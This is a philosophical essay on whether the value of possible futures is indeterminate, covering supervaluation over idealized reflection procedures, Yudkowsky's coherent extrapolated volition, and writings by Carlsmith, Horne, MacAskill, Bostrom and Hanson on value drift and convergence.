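The indeterminacy in that middle zone could be "hard" or "soft". If it is hard, it is false that Salisbury is more impressive than Stonehenge and false that Stonehenge is more impressive than Salisbury. If it is soft, both claims are neither true nor false. Broome argues against hard indeterminacy using what he calls the collapsing principle, that if it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than a church, and not false that the church is more impressive than Stonehenge, then the church is more impressive. "More impressive than Stonehenge" seems vague, so on the way down from St Peter's to the middle zone there should be borderline churches of which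 it is neither true nor false. If the zone were hard, it would be false that Stonehenge is more impressive than these churches. The collapsing principle would then imply that they are more impressive than Stonehenge, which contradicts the assumption that they are borderline. Broome concludes that hard indeterminacy cannot coexist with vague borders and that the whole middle zone is a zone of vagueness. He thinks "better than" behaves in the same way.

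The argument depends mostly on the collapsing principle, which Erik Carlson disputed in 2004. Soft indeterminacy also leaves sharp transitions, because "more impressive than Stonehenge" still stops being true somewhere along the series. Broome, however, regards the change from true to indeterminate as gentler than one from true to false. Ruth Chang rejects both options and holds that items in the middle zone can be comparable as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

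The lives that torekp called incomparable are a case of hard incomparability, whereas the agreement rule usually gives the soft kind. But if every admissible procedure led to the conclusion that two futures are incomparable, they would be determinately incomparable, which is the hard kind.

### The agreement rule as a supervaluation

None of these authors supervaluated over ways of reflecting, but the construction is straightforward. As before, let A(*s*) be the set of procedures that are admissible for a starting point *s*, and assume that there is at least one. Each procedure *r* leads to idealized values, and these make each value sentence X, such as "F is good" or "F is better than G", either true or false. Write v*ᵣ*(X) for the result. Then:

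- X is determinately true if and only if v*ᵣ*(X) is true for every *r* in A(*s*).
- X is determinately false if and only if v*ᵣ*(X) is false for every *r* in A(*s*).
- Otherwise X is indeterminate.

The rule from the start of the report is the case where X is "F is good" or "F is bad". The general version also covers comparisons and compound sentences. The table applies the general version to M, the civilization whose members live in bliss machines, on the assumptions that the woman has just two admissible procedures and that she would prefer the machines to pointless agony even after learning to despise them.

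| Sentence | After trying the machines | After only studying them | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is good | true | false | indeterminate |
| M is not good | false | true | indeterminate |
| M is good or M is not good | true | true | determinately true |
| M is good and M is bad | false | false | determinately false |
| M is good or M is bad | true | true | determinately true |
| M is better than pointless agony | true | true | determinately true |

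The third and fourth rows are matters of logic and meaning, but the fifth is not, since a further procedure might lead to "neutral". From the fifth row she learns that the stakes are real, even though she cannot say whether the future is good or bad. The last row may be the most useful, because someone choosing between two futures of indeterminate value may still find that one is determinately better.

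Fine's penumbral connections have counterparts here. Nothing can be both good and bad, and whatever is better than a good future must itself be good. Broome regards it as a principle of logic that "better than" is transitive, so if F is better than G and G is better than H, then F is better than H. A procedure whose results broke such links would have ended in confusion, and it seems fair to exclude it. Other links are substantive rather than logical. For example, it might be that every procedure leads the woman to praise either both the machines and an equally pleasant drug, or neither. It would then be determinate that the two futures are either both good or both not good, but indeterminate which.

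The definition assumes that every procedure leads to an answer on every question, which Sobel and Rosati gave reasons to doubt. Fine's treatment of incomplete precisifications suggests what to do when reflection leaves something open. He counts a sentence as true at an incomplete point if it is true at every complete point that extends that point. Suppose a woman reflects and settles almost everything but never makes up her mind about M. One can replace her procedure with several points that keep everything she settled and resolve M in different ways. The value of M is then indeterminate, and her verdict on agony still counts. This does not help with a judge who goes mad and settles nothing. The points that extend her would include every possible view, so her procedure still has to be excluded.

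García-Carpintero, in *Supervaluationism and the Report of Vague Contents*, stresses that supervaluation is a technique and that a philosophical account has to explain why it applies. The usual account for vague words is semantic indecision, the idea that speakers' habits never fixed one exact meaning for "old" or "red". The agreement rule needs a parallel claim, that nothing about a person determines one way of idealizing her values. Someone who thought one procedure was uniquely correct could still compute what all the others have in common, but she would have no reason to care about it.

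### Four objections to supervaluation

The most common complaint is that "X or Y" can be true when neither X nor Y is. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, quotes Jamie Tappenden's parody of the critic, who stamps his foot and insists that if "either X or Y" is true then EITHER X OR Y must be true. It is similarly odd to hear that the line has a first bald man but that no man in it qualifies. Varzi thinks that supervaluationists simply have to accept this feature. Fine can add that the alternatives have problems too, because any theory that computes the value of a compound from the values of its parts gives the wrong answer about the blob. The logician Alan Weir asked Piggins and Salles the harder question of why someone who denies that every sentence is true or false should still feel committed to "X or not X".

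The agreement rule can survive this objection fairly easily. Its verdicts on simple sentences such as "F is good" require only that the procedures agree, so someone who dislikes the true disjunctions can reject them and keep the other verdicts. She would lose the third and fifth rows of the table, but she would still know that M is not neutral, because "M is neutral" is a simple sentence that is false on both procedures. Fine no longer defends supervaluation as a theory of vagueness. In a later paper, he treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases, as the line of men might suggest, rather than of a single case.

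The word "determinately" causes a more technical problem. Suppose an argument is valid when it never leads from supertrue premises to a conclusion that isn't supertrue. Then "M is good" entails "M is determinately good", because if the first is true at every point, so is the second. Similarly, "M is not good" entails "M is determinately not good". Each therefore entails "M is either determinately good or determinately not good". But "M is good or M is not good" is always supertrue, and in ordinary logic, proof by cases lets us infer from a disjunction anything that follows from each alternative. Applying it here would prove that no future ever has an indeterminate value. As Roberts explains in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, supervaluationists who define validity this way must restrict proof by cases, along with conditional proof, reductio ad absurdum and contraposition. Contraposition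 would take us from "M is not determinately good" to "M is not good", a mistake people could easily make when applying the agreement rule.

Rosanna Keefe weakens the rules. Her version of proof by cases starts from "determinately X or determinately Y", which is not available for M. But Varzi, following Brian Weatherson, points out that her weakened rules are too weak on their own to prove even "if X then X". One could fix this by keeping the ordinary rules for arguments without "determinately" and using the weaker ones elsewhere, but he finds that ugly. He prefers to redefine validity, so that an argument is valid if, at each point separately, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. At the point that represents trying the machines, "M is good" is true and "M is determinately good" is false, so the step from the first to the second, which caused the trouble, is no longer valid, and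 all the ordinary rules hold. Timothy Williamson objects that this abandons the role of supertruth in reasoning. Varzi answers that people often reason from premises with no definite truth value. His definition suits reflection procedures well, since it is natural to follow one procedure at a time and ask what follows from its conclusions.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argue in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated* that supervaluation rests on a mistake. Their example is Al, who has hair on one ninth of his head. Suppose there is no fact about whether a man with that much hair is bald. They argue that it is then a conceptual truth that Al is a borderline case, because you could not discover that such men are definitely bald, as you might discover something surprising about water. But precisifications are supposed to respect conceptual truths, which is why none of them makes a blob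 both pink and red. A precisification on which Al is definitely bald violates a conceptual truth, and so does one on which he definitely is not, so the sentence "Al is bald" has no admissible precisifications. To the reply that we can always stipulate that Al counts as bald, they answer that a census can stipulate that separated husbands count as bachelors, but this does not show that a married man could be a bachelor.

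Varzi collects several replies. Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin deny that each interpretation must reflect every aspect of a word's meaning. If a vague language is a cluster of precise interpretations, then Al's being a borderline case is a fact about the cluster, and no single interpretation has to reflect it. Fine's claim that a word's possible sharpenings are part of its meaning supports a similar answer. These replies seem strong enough to keep the method viable, but they imply that "admissible" cannot mean "respects everything we know about the word".

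Fodor and Lepore's objection affects the agreement rule differently for realists and idealizing subjectivists. A realist who treats each procedure as a way of making the word "good" precise faces the objection directly and needs one of the replies. An idealizing subjectivist instead uses procedures to ask what a person would come to care about, and nobody expects the woman to be as undecided after ten years of reflection as she is now. But if being torn about pleasure is a deep part of who she is, a procedure that leaves her entirely decided might no longer represent her, for much the same reason that Rosati doubted the authority of a judge with a different personality.

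The remaining objection is about truth. If "M is good" and "M is not good" both lack truth values, a supervaluationist cannot accept the platitude that "M is good" is true if and only if M is good. If she accepted it for both sentences, "M is good or M is not good" would imply that one of them is true. Roberts therefore proposes a version without truth-value gaps. In this version, supertrue sentences are true and superfalse sentences are false, but it does not say that a sentence that is neither lacks a truth value. This preserves the platitude, classical logic, and the solution to the paradox about baldness, which needs only the claim that superfalse sentences are false.

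The drawback is that "M is good" has to be either true or false even though the procedures disagree. Williamson anticipated this version in 1994 and argued that it turns into epistemicism, with its hidden sharp boundaries. Roberts denies that it does. A realist may find the gapless version easy to accept, because she already thinks that a future's goodness does not depend on anyone's reflection. It is harder for an idealizing subjectivist, who thinks that only the procedures' verdicts can make M good, so on her view nothing can make the sentence true or false when they split. She could reply that "it is true that M is good" merely repeats "M is good" and needs no further fact. Either way, the definitions of "determinately good" and "determinately bad" do not mention truth-value gaps, so a supporter of gaps and a follower of Roberts would sort the same futures into the same categories.

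## 2004 to 2026: Should a judgement wait until idealized selves agree?

Someone who learns that a future's value is indeterminate still has to decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, faced this problem in 2004 when he was considering what goal a superintelligent AI should have. He wanted the AI to act on humanity's idealized wishes where they agree and mostly hold back where they don't.

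### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. It is much harder to say how Fred would want someone to design an AI, because he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education to have a view. Yudkowsky expects that different possible versions of Fred would finish that education favouring different designs. Yet even today's Fred, who doesn't know what a paperclip is, would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips.

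Yudkowsky uses three measures of extrapolation, which he admits are ad hoc:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow it down, your volition about the banana is spread.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. You would readily agree to a short-distance volition, while a long-distance one would seem incomprehensible rather than merely annoying.

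Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The third condition matters in cases like that of Fred, who plans to murder Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but he really just hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The last condition is there because people normally change through contact with others, and an extrapolation should not treat them as living alone.

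Imagining people as better than they are can reduce spread or increase it. A man who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But if he is unsure what kind of person he wants to be, millions of his later decisions may depend on his answer.

For Yudkowsky, coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, provided that these have little spread or muddle and that no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but as an illustration we could multiply each group's share of humanity by the strength of its preference on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority's preference has strength 0.1 and the minority's has strength 0.8, the majority scores 0.06 and the minority 0.08. Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier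 to counter coherence than to create it, so the minority might stop the AI from doing what the majority wants without getting its own way.

If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, instead of guessing. Yudkowsky would rather the whole attempt fail visibly and safely than have the AI act on a volition too chaotic to extrapolate.

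### How this differs from the agreement rule

Yudkowsky and supporters of the agreement rule both think that reflection has most authority where it converges. The agreement rule compares the results of different procedures from one starting point, while Yudkowsky also compares the results for different people.

Two hypothetical towns, each with a hundred people, judge the galaxy that Hanson's descendants have filled. In the first town, sixty people would call it good after any admissible procedure, and the other forty would call it bad. In the second town everyone is alike, and each person would call it good after 60% of the admissible procedures and bad after the rest. A poll of idealized townspeople would find about 60% in favour in both towns. But in the first town the galaxy is determinately good relative to sixty people and determinately bad relative to forty, while in the second its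 value is indeterminate relative to everyone.

The agreement rule can give a whole town one answer if each procedure starts from the town as a whole, for example by having everyone debate for centuries. Each procedure then needs some way to settle disputes between people. Yudkowsky instead weighs people's wants against each other in the definition of coherence, so he needs a way to compare how strongly different people want things, and there is no agreed way to do that even for people who exist.

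Yudkowsky also needs probabilities, because spread comes in degrees, whereas the agreement rule does not depend on how many procedures dissent. Taking degrees into account seems like an advantage, but it requires somebody to decide how much each procedure counts. One could weight each procedure by how likely the person is to follow it, but a likely procedure can be a bad one, such as joining a cult.

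The agreement rule and Yudkowsky's proposal also treat warnings differently. Suppose 999 of 1,000 procedures would lead a woman to call a future monstrous, and one would lead her to call it fine. Under the agreement rule, that future is not determinately bad, just as it would not be determinately good if the numbers were reversed. Yudkowsky wants the AI to listen to "no" much more readily than to "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

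His justification is that preventing something usually takes less influence than bringing it about. If a thousand futures are possible, ruling out one leaves people 999 to choose from, whereas steering into one rules out all the others. He also limits the idealized selves' veto by requiring more agreement the more futures a prohibition excludes. Even if they hated music for reasons we could not follow, the AI would probably not take it away, because a ban would exclude most of the futures people now want.

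The contrast arises partly because Yudkowsky is asking what an AI should do, while the agreement rule sorts futures by value. The woman with 999 hostile procedures can consistently say that the future is strictly indeterminate in value and that she will do everything she can to avoid it.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to leave options open when humanity's course is unpredictable because people have not yet made the decisions it depends on. This seems sensible in the second town, since the townspeople may make up their minds. However, their decision would not reveal what the galaxy's value had been all along. Suppose the woman who was torn over the bliss machines happens to try them. If every procedure that starts from her new values now leads to approval, a civilization that lives in the machines is determinately good relative to the person she has become, but its value is still indeterminate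 relative to the person she was.

Waiting can also fail simply because values keep drifting in the meantime. If Hanson is right about selection, the people who finally decide may be the descendants whose values were in question.

### Many advisers, one ranking

Some writers on the forum LessWrong considered a version of Yudkowsky's idea for a single person, building on a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates many versions of that person, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament that votes and trades until it reaches a single view. The result depends heavily on which versions get seats. If most of the person's possible lives would drive her mad, a parliament chosen at random would consist mostly of mad versions of her.

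The same writers did not offer the parliament as a definition of her good, because they thought a definition would have to give an answer in every case. A reader objected that a theory should be no more precise than its subject. A theory of heaps that gave an exact yes or no for every pile of sand would be deeply suspicious.

A supporter of the agreement rule can say much the same about good futures. This does not help Yudkowsky's AI, which has to act even in borderline cases.

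Matthew Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) treats the disagreement as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many rankings into one. It considers accounts on which the idealized preferences of a community of advisers constitute the moral facts. Adler asks whether the advisers might still rank the alternatives differently and, if they do, which alternative is morally better.

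The obvious first step is to do what Sen did with measures of inequality, and call one future better than another if every adviser ranks it higher. To see what this achieves, suppose that three advisers rank futures P, Q and R:

| Adviser | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

Majority voting goes in a circle here, because two of the three advisers prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Requiring unanimity can never produce a circle, because if everyone ranks P above Q and Q above R, then everyone ranks P above R. But in this case it ranks none of the three above another. If all three advisers put a fourth future, S, at the bottom, then S is determinately worse than the others.

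In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking. No such method can respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how individuals rank those two, and avoid copying one individual's ranking. The agreement rule avoids this result by giving up completeness. Another way to avoid it is to deny that idealized advisers could hold every possible ranking. Perhaps no adviser who has reflected properly would rank pointless agony first, and that might rule out the worst conflicts.

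The agreement rule is useful only if idealized selves have a good deal in common, because otherwise they would rarely all agree. If ten advisers each ranked two futures by tossing a coin, for example, the chance of unanimity would be 1 in 512.

### The self the size of a galaxy

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith explains why a person's idealized selves might have less in common than one would hope. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. Someone could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the slot hasn't changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits. Idealization is supposed to produce their values from this tangle, so nobody can hold those values fixed while improving the rest.

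Carlsmith then asks what a person with full information would be like, and imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains intricate tiny machines that bounce light around in complex patterns, computing something for which present-day Joe has no concept. "I guess you could say it's kind of like happiness," galaxy Joe says, and he thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Joe could instead create a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to regard this being as someone who sees what he cannot, or as an alien who started out as him.

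In Yudkowsky's terms this is a long-distance volition, and his scheme would give it little weight as a reason to build the machines. The agreement rule does not discount volitions for distance. If every admissible procedure led to a galaxy Joe who loved the light machines, they would be determinately good relative to Joe, even if he found them baffling.

There would more likely be several galaxy Joes with different tastes. Much of a person's development depends on accidents. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware, so you move there, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. Eventually learning everything may not cancel the effects of such accidents. A fully informed Joe still has to resolve conflicts between his desires, and between his intuitions and his principles. Carlsmith argues that if you can't work out what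 to want for its own sake from some of the facts, you can't work it out from all of them either.

Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that people could use whatever standards of reasoning work in subjects with right answers. For example, if simplicity is a good guide in physics, they could favor simplicity in ethics. Carlsmith doesn't see why they should, because simplicity is valued in physics for leading to the truth, and idealizing subjectivists do not think there is an independent truth about value.

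Carlsmith considers the hope that reflection converges anyway, because the order in which you read and experience things may matter little as long as you avoid obvious missteps. But convergence could also happen for a bad reason. He imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every possible version of himself on the way to full information, whatever that version does to avoid it. By the agreement rule, whatever the idea led them all to favour would be determinately good, unless being infected made a procedure inadmissible. He suspects that an idealizing subjectivist could not explain what would be wrong with being infected.

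His other response is to tolerate the indeterminacy, since all his remotely plausible idealized selves would reject torturing cats and eating bricks. He compares these selves to parties who cannot agree on a voting procedure but all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

Carlsmith also suggests that any of these selves might create a better world than he would create without further reflection. Under the agreement rule, this holds only if each idealized self prefers every other self's world to whatever Carlsmith would make today. Suppose there are two galaxy Joes, and each assigns 1,000 units of value to his own favourite world, none to the other's, and 1 unit to the puppies. The puppies are then determinately good, but neither favourite world is determinately good or determinately better than the puppies, because one Joe assigns it no value.

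A person who insisted on waiting for agreement might therefore settle for puppies when each galaxy Joe can think of something a thousand times better. If value grows in proportion to size, a universe divided equally between their favourite worlds would be worth 500 times as much as the puppies to each of them, which makes it determinately better. But present-day Joe would not understand either half.

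One commenter on the essay recommended idealizing in small steps, with the self at each step endorsing the next, and Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable version to defer to. At first, it would keep the idealized self close to the actual person. The commenter conceded that the approach soon loses its value, because once people have dealt with the obvious problems, they face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. Small steps also don't prevent divergence, since two chains of steps can lead to opposite conclusions even if the person approves of every step in each.

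### Too many ideal selves

Carlsmith's tolerance works only if the plausible idealized selves have enough in common, and Horne's *Too many cooks* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that they do. It replies to the view that subjectivists have an easier time than objectivists, who think our reasons for action don't depend on our desires. Joshua Gert had suggested that desires, unlike objective values, plausibly all have strengths on a single scale. If so, someone whose reasons come from her desires should usually have one best option.

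Horne answers that idealization adds options as well as removing them. It removes the desire to drink from the glass of petrol. But most idealizing subjectivists would also say that a man who has never heard of kiwi fruit already has some reason to try it if he would love it. The same goes for Morris dancing and for careers he has never considered.

The main example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and interesting work, and cares strongly about protecting the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-tech banker in Brussels. Horne adds that she might also do as well as an eco-terrorist, or as the leader of a euphoric cult that opposes having children. An objectivist can reject these last two lives because there are reasons not to kill people or encourage them to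 kill themselves, whatever Greenie wants. A subjectivist can't reject them on those grounds if the terrorist and the cult leader are as well informed and coherent as the banker. The selves couldn't easily settle the matter among themselves either, since the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist.

It is hard to see how to choose among a person's possible ideal selves. Horne thinks there are as many ideal selves as there are consistent sets of desires to start from, and that a set may contain just one desire. Ten desires that never conflict would form 1,023 such sets, though many of them might lead to much the same self. Standards such as simplicity and elegance don't help, because every ideal self already meets them. Horne also sees no agreed way to measure which self is closest to the actual Greenie, and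 no reason to favour that self, given that we idealize people because their present desires are often mistaken.

A supporter of the agreement rule would probably object that a procedure that discards nine of a woman's ten main desires and builds a life around the tenth hardly seems a legitimate way to idealize her values. If the procedure is admissible, human extinction would not be determinately bad relative to Greenie, because the cult leader would presumably welcome a future without people. Carlsmith uses the phrase "remotely plausible" to exclude such selves, but does not explain how it does so.

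Horne's examples are also mostly about how to live, and people who would choose different lives often want the same future. The banker and the marine biologist might agree completely about which futures are good and differ only in how they would help bring one about. Even the terrorist would be horrified by a dead planet. The extreme selves are therefore a bigger problem for judging futures than the number of selves.

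Horne proposes two ways to reach a single answer. In the first, Greenie's ideal selves vote, perhaps by a Borda count, where each self ranks *n* options and gives *n* − 1 points to its favourite, *n* − 2 to the next, and so on. The radical selves' votes might largely cancel out, leaving Greenie with something like climate science. Horne suspects that social choice theorists could solve the technical problems, but dislikes the result because almost nobody could find out how her ideal selves would vote soon enough to act on it. Even if she did find out, she might not care, since the selves that supported the winning option might have done so for incompatible reasons.

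Horne prefers the second proposal, which resembles trusteeship. Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose if she could survey them all. The ordinary, ill-informed Greenie makes this choice, which seems odd, since idealizing was meant to correct her. Horne replies that all the candidates are fully informed and coherent, so she cannot choose wrongly. She might pick the climate scientist, or she might realize that the terrorist is what she had always been looking for.

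Horne acknowledges that the proposal works only if there is a definite fact about which self she would pick. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that there is one, imagining a man called Bob whose plan for working out his values might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast or which books he read first. If Greenie would choose whichever ideal self she happened to meet first, then it is indeterminate which she would choose, and Horne's proposal does not settle what she should do. This matters a great deal to Greenie, who must pick a career and cannot partly become a terrorist, but someone judging futures can more easily accept a partial answer.

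### Will future people converge?

William MacAskill is more interested in whether actual societies will agree after reflection. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares making humanity more likely to survive this century with making the future better if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilization would on average achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of that best value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

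MacAskill's argument does not require moral realism. He says an anti-realist can replace the correct moral view with the preferences she would have after "some ideal reflective process". If there are several such processes, she may get several answers. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and she would value the average surviving future at 10% of the best one after one admissible procedure and at 90% after another. On the second valuation, guaranteeing survival adds 18% of the best value and perfecting the surviving futures adds only 8%, so the comparison reverses. In general, improving surviving futures has more potential if and only if the chance of survival is greater than the fraction of the best value they would achieve anyway. MacAskill's conclusion about scale is therefore determinately true for her if that fraction is below 80% under all her procedures, even if they agree on little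 else.

Will MacAskill thinks future people are unlikely to home in on the best outcomes, and he defends this view in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay written with Fin Moorhouse. The essay's case does not rest on the rarity of great futures alone, because people can aim at rare outcomes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The question is whether people will aim at a great future in the same way. In a forum post about the essay, MacAskill describes what would be needed as "widespread, accurate, and motivational moral convergence". People would have to avoid every major moral mistake and also want to act on what they concluded.

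Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will converge on the same values, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view may be so alien that it fails to motivate people. If it isn't, people start from too many different places to end up with the same highly specific values. The second point fits with what Carlsmith and Horne say about one person. If Greenie's own reflections could end in very different places, eight billion people are even less likely to agree.

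Convergence in a society differs from agreement among procedures. A whole planet might share one outlook because a single movement took control of the schools, although legitimate reflection would have led people in many directions. Every admissible procedure might also lead to the judgement that a future is bad, even though the people building it never stopped to think about whether it was good. And if admissible procedures give different answers about what is best, there is no single correct answer for a society to converge on.

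MacAskill's practical aim is close to Yudkowsky's idea of leaving options open. He wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, a state from which it can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those are. Such a state would plausibly have very little risk of extinction, a variety of flourishing moral views, and important decisions made through careful reflection. He thinks committing today to a particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. If the ideal is indeterminate, though, later generations could reflect well and still have to choose between futures that are each best by some reflection procedures and poor by others.

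Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. Groups with different values could bargain, although threats to destroy what another group values could undo the gains. Bargaining can also help under the agreement rule. MacAskill counts a future as near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and as mostly great if it achieves at least 50%. Suppose that two admissible procedures lead to different ideals, that neither ideal has any value by the other's standard, and that value grows in proportion to resources. A future devoted entirely to one ideal is near-best by one procedure and worthless by the other. If the two ideals share the resources equally, the future achieves 50% by both procedures, so it is determinately mostly great. With three such ideals, an equal split achieves only a third by every procedure, which is below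 the threshold. Trade could improve on an equal split if the ideals call for different things, such as wilderness on Earth and art in distant galaxies.

*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to discuss the series with Moorhouse in April 2026. One contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views about descendants or successors with very different values. On the "humanity forever" view, great futures are recognizably human in their values. A future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about today, even if the successors reflected a great deal and did nothing that people would find offensive. On the other view, which the contributor associates with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", a great future must differ radically from humanity today, including in its values.

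Supporters of both views want to avoid obvious catastrophes, and the contributor thinks they might trade. But nobody has shown that reflection would lead them to agree. If some of a person's admissible procedures led her to the first view and the rest to the second, a civilization of thoughtful, harmless successors would be empty on some procedures and wonderful on others. She could call it determinately not bad, but not determinately good.

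## What the rule says about drifted civilizations, case by case

Thoughtful, harmless successors are a fairly mild case of value drift. The writers who worry most about drift expect competition to shape our descendants, and it may not favor thoughtfulness. The futures they describe are too varied for a single verdict on all drifted civilizations.

### What competition might leave behind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how evolution could destroy everything we care about while technology keeps improving. In one scenario, people whose minds run on computers notice that a specialized program can do their arithmetic better than they can, and that another can put their thoughts into words. They hand over one faculty after another until only a network of efficient programs is left and nobody is conscious. The resulting economy might build things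 more intricate than anything on Earth today, with nobody there to enjoy them.

In Bostrom's other scenario, our descendants may stay conscious, but their lives are all work. He suggests that art, dancing and humour survived evolution partly because they are hard to fake and so advertise a person's qualities. If an auditor could inspect a mind and certify it, nobody would need the advertisement, and people who skipped these activities would outcompete people who didn't. Life might then become endless drudgery for tiny gains in output.

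In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a world an "evolutionary future" if competition pushes it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Agriculture, one of Assadi's examples of an unchosen change, suggests that unchosen futures need not be bad, since plenty of people who reflect on farming today are glad that it caught on. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle stop the competition, and finds it difficult to see what else could.

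Hanson expects selection to prevail under almost any arrangement. In *On Evolved Values*, he considers descendants who live among mobs that punish anyone who breaks their norms. Selection would favour those who please the mob, but they would please it as a means to having more descendants. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people with influence over the government. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and it would work only until we met expanding aliens. He also fears that a frozen civilization would slowly rot, and he doesn't think the escape is worthwhile.

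*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that our descendants will ever have one simple aim. In humans and other evolved agents, fitness works through a huge variety of stand-ins (hunger and fear, for example) spread throughout the organism. Different situations trigger different ones, and they often conflict. The paper treats this as an advantage because it prepares organisms for opportunities and dangers that no amount of intelligence could have predicted. Hanson thinks a single abstract goal would work better when environments vary. The disagreement is about how far a very clever mind could get by reasoning from "have more descendants" to what it should do next. We have no examples of such minds under long selection, so the question is open.

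*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that future people will probably understand these evolutionary forces and may coordinate to prevent them, so it is hard to believe that evolution makes one kind of society inevitable.

We also don't know how much joy a drifted civilization would contain. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that powerful AI would kill everyone. He reads them as arguing that joyful minds are rare, so selection or training is unlikely to produce them. Hanson replies that the same argument would count against every descendant changed by selection, human or not. He also says joy seems likely to be common, but gives no evidence beyond his own impression. Whether our descendants enjoy their lives is a question of fact, so disagreement about it would give us no reason to call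 a future's value indeterminate.

### Why the strangest futures divide people

People can disagree about the value of a drifted civilization even if they know exactly what it is like. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile because the loss of a single element could ruin everything. People who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever, and people who didn't care about reality might spend their lives in experience machines. Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, endorse such futures.

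Perhaps they would change their minds on reflection, or perhaps Yudkowsky would. Carlsmith calls the idea that most people would converge convenient and so far undefended. One reason to doubt it is that two standards can agree closely in ordinary cases but diverge when somebody pushes either to an extreme. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly all moral theories approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor, but their ideal worlds may have almost nothing in common.

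Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one. Carlsmith also imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Each faction might regard a universe full of another's favourite pleasure as nearly worthless.

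Carlsmith is comparing different people here, but the same reasoning could apply to one person's reflection procedures. The procedures all start from the same convictions about familiar cases, so we should expect them to give the same verdicts on futures that resemble those cases and different verdicts on futures that don't. It is uncertain how soon their verdicts would diverge.

### Five futures and five procedures

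The agreement rule is easiest to see at work in an example with numbers. Take the woman who was torn over the bliss machines, and suppose she has exactly five admissible procedures:

- **P1:** she explores every way of life she can before forming any convictions.
- **P2:** she concentrates on what lives feel like to the people who live them.
- **P3:** she guards her attachment to friendship and art, and gives it up only if an argument forces her to.
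- **P4:** copies of her debate for centuries.
- **P5:** she questions people from every period of history before making up her mind.

Four of the five futures she considers resemble ones other writers have discussed. The miserable workers are like Bostrom's drudges, except that they are outright miserable. The mindless economy is what his outsourcers leave behind. The happy descendants have lost art and friendship but enjoy their lives, as Hanson thinks changed minds often would. Another civilization devotes itself to pursuits that nobody alive today could understand, much as Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self loves his light machines.

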